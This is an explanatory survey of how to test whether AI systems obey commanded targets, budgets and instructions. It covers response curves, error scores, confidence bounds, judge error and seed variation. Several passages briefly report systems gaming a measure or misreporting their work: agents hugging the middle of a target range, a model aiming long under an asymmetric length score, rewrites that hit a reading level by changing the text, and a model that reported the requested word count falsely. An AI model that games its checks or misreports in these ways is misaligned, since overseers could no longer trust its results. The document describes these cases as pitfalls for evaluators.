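# Measuring whether AI systems obey the targets, budgets and instructions they are given

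## What it means for a system to obey a command

Many AI systems take instructions about their own behavior while they run, such as a word limit for a language model, a target score for a game-playing agent, or a speed for a walking robot. A system can behave well without following such an instruction. Suppose a user asks a language model to summarize an article in 100 words, then in 200, then in 400, and each time it writes about 250. All three summaries may be accurate and pleasant to read, but the number in the request had no effect on their length.

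When a system that writes summaries ignores a number it is given, the result is a nuisance. It becomes a safety problem when people rely on the number to limit the collisions a warehouse robot may risk or the money a purchasing agent may spend. A safety limit protects no one if it has no effect on what the system does, and people may take more chances around the machine because they believe the limit works.

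A *command* is a value or instruction, such as the number in the user's request, that a system receives at run time and that specifies what its behavior should achieve or stay within. A *conditioned system* is one trained model whose behavior should change with the command, without retraining. The walking-robot controller in *When Is a Learned Command Adapter Worth It?* (2026) is a typical example. Its command is three numbers (forward speed, sideways speed and turning rate), and its learned parameters stay fixed when those numbers change.

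To compare behavior with a command, a tester needs a *readout*, a function that turns behavior into the number in question. For a word limit that is a word counter. Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *GenCtrl*, take the term from control theory, and their example is the one-line computer function that returns the length of a string. The *achieved value* is what the readout gives for one run, or for the average of several. Plotting achieved value against commanded value gives the *response curve*, which for a perfectly obedient summarizer is the diagonal and for the model above is a flat line at 250. The *tracking error* is the achieved value minus the commanded one, here +150, +50 and −150 words. (Boiling such errors down to one score takes some care, since these three nearly cancel.)

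*Commandability* is how closely a system's behavior follows its command across the range of commands it may receive. The range matters because a model that always writes 250 words, whatever length is requested, would show no error if it were tested only with requests for 250 words. "Obey" here refers only to the match between command and behavior, and does not imply understanding or intent.

A system can also reach the commanded value but change something else in the process. Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2025), in *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*, asked models to rewrite texts and scored each rewrite for reading difficulty, formality, variety of vocabulary and length. If the user asks only for a longer text and the rewrite is also more formal, the shift in formality is a *side effect*, meaning a change in a property that the user did not ask to change.

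The model stuck at 250 words is an exaggeration. In *A Closed-Loop Control Architecture for Reliable Constraint Satisfaction in LLM Text Generation* (2026), three fairly recent commercial models missed a requested length by 7 to 12 percent, averaging about two attempts per text. Still, real response curves do seem to have flat stretches. In *Interpreting and Controlling Model Behavior via Constitutions for Atomic Concept Edits*, Kalibhat, Wang and colleagues (2026) edited prompts piece by piece and had a language model summarize which edits changed the output. According to one summary, requesting a word count close to what the model would write anyway often fails to change the length. This generalization was written by a model and doesn't include a rate, so it is more a hypothesis to test than a finding.

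### Targets, budgets and yes-or-no instructions

What counts as a miss depends on the kind of command. A *target* is a command to hit a value, so an error in either direction counts. A *budget* is a command not to exceed a value, so only going over is a violation. With a floor, such as "at least 500 words", only falling short is a violation. A yes-or-no instruction, such as "do not mention prices", is either obeyed or not, so the tester gets a number only by repeating the run and counting how often the system obeyed.

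The summarizer misses all three requests if they are treated as targets. If the user had written "at most 100", "at most 200" and "at most 400", the same outputs would satisfy only the last.

A model's score can depend on whether the command sets an exact value, a maximum or a minimum. *LIFEBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) gave 26 language models length requests worded as "equal to", "at most" and "at least", and scored each form separately out of 100. GPT-4o got 49.1 for exact lengths, 97.0 for maximums and 72.6 for minimums. Anyone who saw only the score for maximums would think GPT-4o had excellent control of length. The comparison is rough because the scoring formulas differ between the forms, and the models are now old.

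*MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026) provides a more recent example of a budget. In this benchmark, models read a packet of military planning documents and write a brief. When the prompt stated a limit of 3,000 words, GPT-6 Astra averaged 2,333 words and never went over. It averaged 7,084 words when the prompt set no limit, so the limit changed what it wrote. It still obeyed the limit when it left words unused, 667 on average. Gemini 3.8 Flash went over the limit in all 30 of its briefs and averaged 5,239 words.

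Yes-or-no instructions are the easiest to misjudge, because a system often does what the instruction says without being told. *Constrained Command-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Bandit Strategy Selection in Real-Time Strategy Games* (2026) describes a game-playing agent with sixteen commands. Training pushed the agent to satisfy each command at least 80 percent of the time, and by the end the success rates ranged from 75 to 100 percent. But when the experimenters changed one command at a time mid-game, the commands about military posture and workers did not change the agent's play. Its default behavior already met some of the criteria. A success rate alone therefore cannot show whether a command affects what the agent does.

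### Following a reference signal

Control engineers have worked on a version of this problem for far longer than AI researchers. A thermostat compares the temperature someone chose, called the set point, with the temperature its sensor measures, and turns the heating up or down according to the difference. When the set point changes, engineers judge the thermostat by how long the room takes to reach the new temperature, whether it overshoots, and how large an error remains. Two of their measures, tracking error and the response curve, apply to AI systems with little change.

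A language model that writes an answer in one pass has no word counter to serve as its sensor. Zhang and colleagues tested whether models could do the counting themselves by having each one append a word count to its text, but the counts were unreliable. They single out GLM-4-9B-Chat, which reported the requested length even when its text was longer or shorter. One remedy is an external program that measures each draft and requests another if the length is outside an accepted range. In reinforcement learning, some agents receive commands that include a running tally of what they have achieved.

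### Agents that take a desired return as input

Reinforcement learning trains an agent through numerical rewards. At each step the agent observes the state of its environment, takes an action and receives a reward. A *policy* is the rule that determines the action, or the probability of each action, in each state. An *episode* is one run from a starting state to an end, and the *return* is the sum of the rewards over all or part of an episode. Some problems also have a *cost*, a second number that the environment gives at each step for things the designers want to limit, such as collisions or energy use.

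Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the policy with the highest expected return, and such a policy takes no command, whereas a goal-conditioned policy takes one in the form of a goal. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) defines a goal-conditioned policy as a function that takes the history so far and a goal, gives probabilities over actions, and becomes an ordinary policy when the goal is fixed. The actions can differ from goal to goal but don't have to, so a policy that ignores the goal still fits the definition.

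In a return-conditioned agent, the command is a desired return. Schmidhuber (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning Upside Down*, set out the principle, and Srivastava, Shyam and colleagues (2019), in *Training Agents Using Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning*, turned it into a working algorithm. Their commands have the form "obtain return $d^r$ in the next $d^h$ steps". The algorithm picks a moment in a recorded episode, adds up the rewards that followed, and counts the steps they took. It then trains a network to predict the action taken at that moment from the state, the sum and the count. Even low-scoring episodes are useful for training, because an episode that earned 3 points is a correct example of how to earn 3 points.

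With few states and actions no network is necessary, and counting will do:

$$B(a \mid s, d^r, d^h) = \frac{N(a, s, d^r, d^h)}{N(s, d^r, d^h)}$$

The denominator is the number of recorded stretches that start in state $s$, last $d^h$ steps and earn $d^r$, and the numerator is the number of those that begin with action $a$. The network is meant to fill in the combinations that the records lack.

An operator gives the trained agent a desired return and a number of steps. After each step, a program subtracts the reward just earned from the desired return and one from the number of steps. A toy environment from the same paper shows why the subtraction matters. From the start, action $a_2$ earns 1 point and ends the episode. Action $a_1$ earns 2 points and leads to a second state, where the only action, $a_3$, loses a point and ends the episode. An agent told to get 1 point in one step should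 take $a_2$. If it is given two steps instead, it should take $a_1$ and collect 2 points. The program then updates the command to "−1 point in one step", so the agent should take $a_3$.

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Decision Transformer*, brought a similar idea to the transformer, the type of network behind language models. The network reads a sequence of desired returns, states and actions and predicts the next action, much as a language model predicts the next word. At step $t$ the desired return still to come, or return-to-go, is

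$$\hat{R}_t = R^{\text{target}} - \sum_{t'=1}^{t-1} r_{t'}$$

where $R^{\text{target}}$ is the return that the operator asked for and $r_{t'}$ is the reward at step $t'$. If the operator asks for 100 points and the agent earns 30 in its first ten steps, the input at the eleventh is 70. A value of zero at the end of the episode means an exact hit, and a negative one means the agent earned too much.

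Both teams plotted obtained returns against requested ones and found that they rose together, closely on some tasks. The method does not guarantee this, because training rewards the network for predicting the recorded action, and the state alone may be enough to predict it. Srivastava and colleagues got very inconsistent results when they placed the command next to the state in the input. They had more success with networks in which one set of inputs scales the effect of the other, which makes the command hard to ignore. Tanaka, Abe and colleagues (2024), in *Return-Aligned Decision Transformer*, examined a Decision Transformer trained on a simulated four-legged robot and found that its first layer gave the return-to-go very little weight and that the robot overshot every target they set.

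The choice of training episodes also matters. Srivastava and colleagues wanted high scores, so they kept only the best episodes seen so far. They warn that the finished agent may not reliably obey commands for low scores. Data coverage, meaning how often the training data contains behavior that matches a command, was thin for those commands.

Chance causes a subtler problem. Suppose a gamble yields 100 points one time in ten and otherwise nothing, and every recorded episode with a return of 100 began with that gamble. An agent given the command "100" will then gamble every time and average 10 points. Its training examples showed that the gamble can produce 100 points, but not that it reliably does.

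### The best return within a budget

A desired return is a target. The usual way to pose a budget in reinforcement learning is the constrained decision problem, which asks for the policy $\pi$ that earns the most while its expected cost stays at or below a budget $d$:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t r_t\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t c_t\Big] \le d$$

Here $r_t$ and $c_t$ are the reward and the cost at step $t$, and $\mathbb{E}_{\pi}$ is the average over episodes in which the agent follows $\pi$. For example, a delivery robot might earn a point per parcel and incur a cost of 1 per collision, with a budget of 2. If it has no collisions in nine episodes and twenty in the tenth, its average cost is exactly 2, so it is within its budget. Whoever set the budget may have meant it to limit every single episode, which is a stricter constraint and has to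 be written separately in the formula.

In the basic version, the budget $d$ is fixed before training. A conditioned system takes $d$ as an input, so one model has to solve the problem for many budgets. The ideal response curve generally rises and then flattens, instead of being a diagonal. Suppose the robot's most profitable policy without a limit has 6 collisions per episode. As the budget grows from 2 to 6, the robot should generally use the extra allowance, because rushing delivers more parcels. Budgets of 6, 10 and 50 should all produce the same behavior, so the curve should be flat from 6 onward. Some budgets may be too small for any policy to meet.

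### Capability and judgment are separate questions

Capability is whether the system can produce the behavior at all, under any command. Cheng and colleagues use two terms to distinguish capability from obedience. An output value is reachable if some input gets the model to produce it, and the model is calibrated if the output follows the request. They found that with five worked examples in the prompt and five rounds of feedback, two small models, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B, could both reach the full range of formality scores, but Qwen3-4B matched the requested scores more closely.

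A more capable model is not necessarily more commandable. In the planning benchmark, Muse Spark 1.3 wrote the best briefs but broke the word limit in 23 of 30, while Gemma 4 31B wrote the worst and never broke it. The graders cut every brief at 3,000 words, so the extra length did not count toward the score. Whether capability or commandability matters more depends on the use. Tanaka and colleagues give the example of computer opponents in video games, where developers need one agent that can play at both beginner and expert levels. A more capable agent that always plays at full strength would be no use to beginners.

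A measure of obedience does not judge whether the command was wise, which is a question about the person who gave it. A delivery robot that stays within a budget of 50 collisions has obeyed, but it can still be dangerous. Conversely, a language model that refuses to write a 400-word threat misses its word count by 400, but nobody should want to train it to reduce that error.

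## Choosing the commands, the measurements and the number of runs

A test of commandability needs more than one command. Simsir, Demiray and Oguz (2026), in *Reachability-Aware Diffusion Policy Optimization*, compared ways of training agents on ten safety tasks and gave nearly every agent the same cost budget of 25 per episode. That is sensible for comparing training methods, but it can't show whether a conditioned system would act differently with a budget of 5 than with one of 50.

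### The range and spacing of commands

The behavior in the training data is a natural guide to the range of targets. Tanaka and colleagues took the returns in their data, dropped the bottom and top 5 percent, and placed seven targets at equal intervals across the remaining range. They could instead have spaced the targets by percentile, with the same number of recorded episodes between neighboring targets.

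The spacing of the targets can change the test a lot. Suppose 900 of 1,000 recorded episodes earned between 80 and 100 points, and the other 100 earned between 0 and 80, with an even spread within each group. If seven targets are spaced in equal steps from 0 to 100, five are below 80. If they are spaced by percentile, only the lowest is below 80, and the other six are between 81 and 100. An agent that ignored every target below 80 would still do well on the percentile-spaced test.

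Equal steps are therefore the better default for measuring commandability. Percentile spacing is suitable for testing only whether the agent can tell apart commands that were common in training. For lengths, equal ratios (100, 200, 400 and 800 words) often make more sense, since a 50-word miss matters more at 100 words than at 800.

The tester should deliberately include the value the system produces without any command, both ends of the training range, and a few values beyond it. Results for the values beyond the range should be reported separately, because a command there may be achievable but absent from the training data, or it may be impossible, and an average over all commands would hide the difference. Chang and colleagues avoided this problem by requesting only changes they considered feasible. If a text already scored 0.8 out of 1 for formality, they never asked for an increase of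 more than 0.2.

### Common requests and rare combinations

When a command has several parts, the tester also has to decide how often each combination should appear. Chang and colleagues point out that users often ask for text that is "more formal and longer" but rarely for text that is "more formal but shorter". They sampled their requests evenly from the possible combinations so that rare ones would count as much as common ones.

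Suppose a model's average error is 10 on the common request and 60 on the rare one, which makes up 2 percent of use. A tester who samples real requests will find an average error of about 11, while one who tests both equally will find 35. The 11 describes a typical user's experience, but the 35 is a closer measure of commandability. The even test is usually more useful because the tester can also calculate the 11 from it, by weighting the two errors at 98 and 2 percent. Estimating the 35 from real requests is hard, because a sample of 200 would contain only about four of the rare kind.

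The average may be the wrong summary for safety limits. The most recent official guidance, from an international network of government AI evaluators, is NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). It suggests using average accuracy to describe typical performance and worst-case statistics to assess risk.

### Exact numbers and vague words

A realistic test has to include vague commands such as "Make it slightly longer", because users do talk this way. Such commands are less clear than "Write 200 words", which leaves only small matters open, such as whether the title counts. If a model adds 150 words when the tester had 50 in mind, the prompt may be at fault.

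Chang and colleagues dealt with this by scoring changes in ranges as broad as the words in their commands. They put each attribute on a scale from 0 to 1 that covered the middle 95 percent of their texts. They used "slightly" for changes below 0.2, "much" for changes above 0.5, and neither word for changes in between. They then sorted the models' results into the same ranges. Their length scale ran from 78 to 1,509 words, so "slightly longer" meant up to about 286 extra words.

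This removes only part of the ambiguity. Most people would say a 100-word note expanded to 300 words is much longer, but on this scale the change is slight. Chang and colleagues expect some of the measured error to come from models that read "slightly" and "much" differently. A tester can roughly estimate the effect by phrasing each command in several ways and checking how far the response curve moves.

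Testers also tend to revise a prompt until the system responds well. NAAIMES recommends tuning the prompt on different test items from those used for the published result, and calls failing to do so one of the most common and consequential mistakes. As a starting point, it suggests 70 to 80 percent of the items for tuning and 20 to 30 percent for the final test.

### Checking the readout

A tester who doesn't check the readout will mistake its errors for the system's. For this reason Chang and colleagues chose attributes that a fixed formula can compute. A formula gives the same answer every time and anyone can inspect it, but it can still measure the wrong thing. Their score for reading difficulty was the Flesch-Kincaid grade level:

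$$0.39 \times \frac{\text{words}}{\text{sentences}} + 11.8 \times \frac{\text{syllables}}{\text{words}} - 15.59$$

A 300-word post with 20 sentences and 1.3 syllables per word gets a grade of 5.6. The same post without its full stops counts as one sentence and gets a grade of 117. The social media posts in the collection often lacked punctuation, so the researchers made sure each paragraph ended with a full stop before scoring.

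Some attributes, such as politeness, have no good formula, so the tester needs a learned scorer or a *model judge*, a language model that grades the output. Chang and colleagues checked their formulas against a small judge, Llama 3.1 8B, by having it pick which of two versions of a text ranked higher on each attribute. The judge's choice matched the formula's 84 percent of the time on length, 73 percent on difficulty and on formality, and 67 percent on variety of vocabulary. Guessing would give about 50 percent. Where the two differed on length, the word counter is surely right, although the judge was asked which version was "more verbose", which is not quite the same as longer. On formality, a tester can't tell from the agreement rate alone whether the formula or the judge is wrong. Finding out takes human ratings, and NAAIMES recommends comparing any automatic score with human judgments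 on a representative sample.

Human labels can also correct a judge's violation rate. Let $p$ be the true rate, $s$ the share of real violations that the judge catches, and $f$ the share of acceptable outputs that it wrongly flags. The judge's rate will then be

$$q = s\,p + f\,(1-p)$$

With $p = 2\%$, $s = 90\%$ and $f = 5\%$, the judge's rate $q$ is 6.7 percent, more than three times the true rate. A tester who knows $s$ and $f$ can calculate $p = (q-f)/(s-f)$. In practice, the tester can only estimate $s$ and $f$ from a limited number of labels, and the result should include that uncertainty. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) gives a procedure for certifying that a failure rate is below a threshold, using a large set of outputs graded by a judge and a small set labeled by people.

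Collecting more outputs doesn't reduce the error that comes from the choice of judge and judge prompt. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) reports that in two applications, the usual standard errors, which measure how far an estimate typically falls from the truth by chance, were 53 to 70 percent smaller than the corrected ones because they left out this error. Suppose the choice of judge and prompt typically shifts a violation rate by 3 percentage points, and chance variation in the outputs adds 5 points when there are 100 of them. With 10,000 outputs, the 5 points shrink to 0.5 but the 3 remain, so a confidence interval based on the outputs alone is about six times too narrow. Averaging over several judges and prompts helps reduce the remaining error.

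A system can also meet the measured target without doing the intended task. For example, a model asked to rewrite a text at a certain reading level could hit that level by writing an unrelated text. Chang and colleagues therefore had a judge check that each rewrite still matched its original, and reviewed every rejection by hand.

Tolerances cause problems that are harder to notice. Goikoetxea and Palacián (2026), in *GCIMOPT*, trained small networks to move simulated machines to commanded positions, and counted a robot arm as having arrived once it was within 2 centimeters. Their larger networks then appeared to beat the mathematical optimum by 0.2 to 0.3 percent, because the optimal solution had to reach the exact position and the networks did not.

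Two low-effort checks catch many of these problems before the main test. The tester can run the readout on cases with known values and compare two batches of output from the same system under the same command, which should show no real difference. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a method that includes both checks.

### Starting states and what stays fixed

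Behavior depends on the situation as well as the command. A long article tends to get a longer summary than a short one, whatever the requested length. Each command should therefore meet the same starting states, which may be source texts, maps or positions. The tester can then subtract results state by state, and the standard error of the average difference is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{\text{Var}(d_i)}{n}}$$

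where $d_i$ is the difference between two commands in starting state $i$ and $n$ is the number of states. If long articles add 60 words under both commands, the 60 cancels. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) gives the same formula for comparing two models on shared questions.

The choice of starting states limits what the result covers. Goikoetxea and Palacián used 2,000 fixed pairs of start and goal for each machine. Their two-dimensional drone could start at any tilt and at up to 5 meters per second along each axis. Their three-dimensional drone always started at rest in a level hover, so its success rate doesn't show whether it can recover from a tumble.

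Even with well-chosen states, a tester might be estimating performance either on the questions in a benchmark or on the wider population of similar questions. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), separates the two. The second estimate needs wider uncertainty intervals, because another sample of questions might have been harder.

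*Memory or a Clock?* (2026) compares neural-network agents with and without memory in small grid worlds. With 64 test maps, no number of training runs was enough to estimate the memoryless agent's success on new maps to within 5 percentage points. Its success varied too much from map to map, so only more maps would have helped.

The tester should hold everything else fixed and record it, including the model version, the provider, the rest of the prompt and the sampling settings. One of those settings, temperature, controls randomness in a language model's output, and setting it to zero is supposed to remove that randomness. Even at zero, the tester needs more than one run per command, because NAAIMES warns that outputs still vary, for example because of how providers batch requests.

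### What a clean record rules out

Suppose an agent stays within its collision budget in 100 independent runs. If its true violation rate is $p$, the chance of such a clean record is $(1-p)^{100}$. The 95 percent upper bound is the rate at which that chance falls to 5 percent:

$$(1-p)^{100} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/100} \approx 0.03$$

If an agent commits no violations in 100 runs, the 95 percent upper confidence bound on its true violation rate is still about 3 percent. An agent that breaks its budget in 2 percent of runs would pass such a test 13 percent of the time. For $n$ runs without a violation, the bound is about $3/n$, so ruling out a rate of 1 percent takes about 300 clean runs, and ruling out 0.1 percent takes about 3,000. A single violation in 100 runs raises the bound to 4.7 percent.

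If a tester tries ten budgets and gets 100 runs without a failure on each, the 3 percent upper bound on each budget's failure rate has up to a 5 percent chance of being wrong. With independent tests, the chance that at least one of the ten bounds is wrong can reach $1 - 0.95^{10}$, or 40 percent. To be 95 percent confident in all ten, the tester can use 99.5 percent confidence for each. This raises the bound to 5.2 percent, and getting it back to 3 percent takes about 175 runs per budget.

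Pooling the 1,000 runs gives a bound of 0.3 percent, but only on the average violation rate over the ten budgets. An agent that breaks one budget 3 percent of the time and never breaks the others has exactly that average.

False alarms multiply in the same way when the tester compares commands. A common remedy is the Holm correction, in which the tester sorts the ten p-values from smallest to largest, compares the first with 0.05/10, the second with 0.05/9 and so on, and stops at the first one that exceeds its threshold. *Knowledge After Collapse* (2026), on the factual accuracy of language models, applies the correction within groups of hypotheses chosen in advance. Choosing them in advance matters because a tester who picks the interesting comparisons after seeing the results has in effect run all the others too.

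### Runs that are not independent

The 3 percent bound assumed 100 independent runs. Suppose they were really ten runs from each of ten starting positions. Runs from the same position tend to turn out alike, so they carry less information. A standard approximation for the effective number of runs is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

where $m$ is the number of runs per position and $\rho$ is the correlation between runs from the same position. At $\rho = 0.5$ the 100 runs are worth about 18, and the bound rises from 3 to about 15 percent. At $\rho = 1$ they are worth ten, and the bound is 26 percent. A clean record can't reveal $\rho$, because every run had the same outcome. The cautious choice is to count positions instead of runs.

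When results do vary, the tester can measure the effect of clustering from the data, for example by resampling whole clusters to compute the interval. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* resamples whole questions together with all their paraphrases. Clustering also matters in the text-rewriting test of Chang and colleagues, where 2,048 requests came from 64 source texts. The correction can be large. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for such calculations, cites work in which clustered standard errors were more than three times the usual ones.

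### Episodes, prompts and training seeds

Training is also random. A *training seed* is the number that fixes the random choices in training, such as a network's initial weights and the order of the training examples. Goikoetxea and Palacián trained one version of their three-dimensional drone controller with five seeds, changing nothing else, and got success rates of 93, 79, 78, 72 and 26 percent.

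With 2,000 test runs per controller, the random sampling of starts and goals gives each controller's result a standard error of about 1 percentage point. Someone who tested only the best controller would have had a precise estimate of 93 percent, without learning that the next training run might give 26 percent. The figures also overstate the method's typical performance, because the researchers used the best saved version from each training run. A larger network did much better, with all five seeds scoring between 94 and 99 percent.

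The number of training seeds a study needs depends on its claim. A test of whether a particular commercial model obeys word limits has only one trained model to work with, so it needs more prompts and more runs of that model. A claim about a training method needs several trained models. *Density-Guided Bootstrap Boundaries for Latent World-Model Reinforcement Learning* (2026) correctly averages the episodes within each training run before treating its ten seeds as the independent units. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning for language models, accepts a single seed for measurements such as speed, but not for a 2-point gain in accuracy or a claim that a method is stable.

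A clean record across seeds also has its limits. In *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (2026), the 95 percent interval for an outcome that occurred with none of 50 training seeds still reached 7.1 percent. (The calculation used above for 100 runs would give 5.8 percent. The difference comes from the type of interval.)

A confidence interval computed from very few seeds can be too wide or too narrow. *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, found that intervals shrank on average by more than half from two seeds to three, and by nearly half from three to five. On two tasks, though, the interval was wider with 20 seeds than with three, because the first three happened to give similar results.

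If $T$ trained models each face the same $S$ starting states $R$ times, the standard error of the overall average is roughly

$$\text{SE} \approx \sqrt{\frac{\sigma_T^2}{T} + \frac{\sigma_S^2}{S} + \frac{\sigma_R^2}{T S R}}$$

where the three $\sigma$ terms are the typical variation between trained models, between starting states, and between repeated runs. (This leaves out the possibility that a state is hard for one model and easy for another.) Take 10, 20 and 30 points for the three, with 3 models, 100 states and 10 repeats. The standard error is 6.1 points. A hundred times as many repeats leaves it at 6.1, while training 12 models instead of 3 brings it down to 3.5.

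Repeated runs matter when testing language models because the same model can answer the same prompt differently. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) analyzed 12,000 answers to a creative task about finding unusual uses for plastic bottles. Differences between answers by the same model to the same prompt accounted for 11 to 34 percent of the variation. With one answer per prompt, a tester can't separate that variation from the effect of the prompt.

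Official guidance doesn't give a standard number of runs. When NIST asked for comments on a draft guide in early 2026, its *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* described consistent evaluation practices as "only beginning to emerge". NAAIMES recommends several trials per item and a power analysis, which calculates how many runs a test needs to detect a difference of a given size. Its guidance is mainly about capability tests and doesn't cover agents, so people who test agents have to adapt it.

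A power analysis can show that a comparison needs hundreds of runs. In *Memory or a Clock?*, detecting a 10-point difference in how often two kinds of network learn a task takes 93 training seeds, and a 5-point difference takes 369. Final success rates are much easier to measure reliably than the yes-or-no verdict on whether a network learned the task, so a tester who can't afford hundreds of training runs may do better to change the measurement. Messing recommends a small pilot to estimate each source of variation and show whether to spend the next dollar on more judges, more prompts or more runs.

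## Scoring how closely behavior follows the command

The tester now has a commanded value $c_i$ and an achieved value $y_i$ for each run. The response curve shows all these pairs and is worth plotting before calculating any scores. But comparing twenty systems, or one system before and after an update, requires summary scores, and each of the usual ones leaves some kinds of failure undetected.

### The size and direction of errors

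The *signed bias* is the average tracking error. The *mean absolute error*, or MAE, is the average size of the errors, ignoring their signs:

$$\text{bias} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (y_i - c_i) \qquad\qquad \text{MAE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} |y_i - c_i|$$

The summarizer that always writes 250 words, with errors of +150, +50 and −150, has a bias of only 17 words but an MAE of 117. Bias is still worth reporting because, unlike MAE, it shows whether a system tends to run long or short.

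Some testers prefer the root-mean-square error, the square root of the average squared error, which gives large misses more weight. *Forecast verification*, a guide by meteorologists to scoring forecasts, warns that this can encourage conservative forecasting. An agent trained or selected on this score could likewise do well by staying near the middle of the target range, where no target is very far away.

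If the tester repeats each command, taking the absolute error of each run before averaging is the safer default, because most users see one run and not the average of many. Suppose an agent told to score 50 gets 0 in half its runs and 100 in the other half. Its average score is exactly 50, so averaging first gives an error of 0, even though every run misses by 50.

Relative error is often more informative for lengths. *Length Value Model* (2026) divides the error by the requested length and converts the result, LD, into a score out of 100. For an exact length, the score is $100\,e^{5\,LD}$ if the text is too short and $100\,e^{-2\,LD}$ if it is too long. A text 20 percent too short gets 37 points, and one 20 percent too long gets 67. A model that can't hit lengths precisely could therefore raise its score by aiming slightly above the requested length.

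The *hit rate* is the share of runs that land within a chosen tolerance of the target. It is easy to explain, and it suits cases where landing close to the target is as good as matching it exactly. However, it doesn't distinguish a miss by 6 from a miss by 60, and a tester can make almost any system look good by widening the tolerance.

### The slope of the response curve

None of these scores directly measures whether behavior changes when the command changes. For that, the tester can fit a straight line $y = a + b\,c$ to the response curve by least squares:

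$$b = \frac{\sum_i (c_i - \bar{c})(y_i - \bar{y})}{\sum_i (c_i - \bar{c})^2} \qquad\qquad a = \bar{y} - b\,\bar{c}$$

The slope $b$ is the average change in the achieved value per unit change in the command. The intercept $a$ is the line's value when the command is zero. If the system obeys perfectly, the slope is 1 and the intercept is 0.

Two correlations are also common. *Linear correlation* measures how close the points are to some straight line, and *rank correlation* measures whether higher commands go with higher achieved values, whatever the shape of the curve. Both run from −1 to 1.

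The table compares four imaginary agents on seven targets equally spaced from 0 to 100. The first always scores 50. The second always scores 28.6 points more than it was told to. The third scores halfway between the target and 50, and the fourth hits targets up to 50 exactly but can't score higher. The hit rate counts scores within 5 points of the target as hits.

| Agent | MAE | Bias | Slope | Intercept | Linear correlation | Rank correlation | Hits |
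|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 50 | 28.6 | 0 | 0 | 50 | undefined | undefined | 1 of 7 |
| Target plus 28.6 | 28.6 | +28.6 | 1 | 28.6 | 1 | 1 | 0 of 7 |
| Halfway to 50 | 14.3 | 0 | 0.5 | 25 | 1 | 1 | 1 of 7 |
| Exact up to 50 | 14.3 | −14.3 | 0.5 | 10.7 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 4 of 7 |

The first agent ignores the command and the second follows every change in it, yet they have the same MAE, and the first even has a higher hit rate. The second agent is far more useful, because changing the command can't correct the first agent's errors, while an operator who knows the second agent's offset can ask for 28.6 points less, at least for targets above 28.6.

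The last two agents have the same MAE and slope, but their bias and correlations differ. The fourth agent's slope also depends on which targets the tester chose, and would have been 1 if the targets had stopped at 50.

Correlation has a similar weakness. Suppose an agent hits its targets on average, with random scatter of about 10 points from run to run. Its linear correlation is about 0.96 over targets from 0 to 100 but only about 0.55 over targets from 40 to 60, even though it is equally accurate in both ranges. Correlations from tests with different target ranges are therefore not comparable.

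Researchers who study *steering vectors* have the most experience with slopes as a score. A steering vector is a list of numbers that they add to a language model's internal activations to bring out some behavior, and a multiplier sets its strength. *Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024) tried seven multipliers from −1.5 to 1.5 and defined steerability as the slope of the fitted line. A negative slope means that the vector has the opposite of the intended effect. (A slope of 1 has no special meaning here, because the multiplier and the behavior are in different units.)

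Later work shows two limits of using a single slope. The average slope can be positive even when some inputs respond in the wrong direction, so *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) also reports the fraction of inputs that do. For example, if the slope is +1 on 80 percent of inputs and −1 on the rest, the average is still 0.6. The response may also not be linear. In *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026), the effect on two of five traits grew with the multiplier until the model's output suddenly broke down. For a third trait, medium multipliers made performance worse and high ones produced a new, stable behavior.

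One precaution is to report a slope only when a line fits well. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) requires the line to account for at least 90 percent of the variation in the results. The agent that lands halfway to 50 would pass this check, but the agent that can't score above 50 would fail because the line accounts for only 79 percent of the variation in its results. *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (2026) avoids ratios of slopes because they depend on the strengths tested and stop working near a ceiling. For targets, the slope still seems worth reporting alongside the plot and the range of commands.

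### A baseline that ignores the command

An agent can get an MAE of 28.6 by always scoring 50, so that number alone doesn't show whether it follows the command. Every score therefore needs a baseline, which is the score of a system that ignores the command. For MAE, the strictest constant baseline is the median of the targets, since no other constant has a smaller error. For a yes-or-no instruction, the baseline is how often the system does the right thing without being told.

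Random behavior is a weaker baseline than constant output and can make a system look better than it is. Cheng and colleagues asked language models for stories with a specified formality between 0 and 1. They note that random formality would give an MAE of one third, compared with about 0.25 for their largest model, which had 14 billion parameters. But a model that ignored the request and wrote every story at a formality of 0.5 would also get 0.25. The large model was not ignoring the request, since its output correlated with the requested formality.

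Meteorologists build the baseline into a *skill score*, which compares a forecast with a simple reference such as the long-term average. For MAE it becomes

$$\text{skill} = 1 - \frac{\text{MAE}}{\text{MAE}_{\text{baseline}}}$$

A perfect system gets 1, a system no better than the baseline gets 0, and a worse one gets a negative score. In the table, the first two agents have a skill of 0 and the last two have 0.5. The agent with the constant offset gets no credit for its slope of 1, so skill should accompany the slope instead of replacing it.

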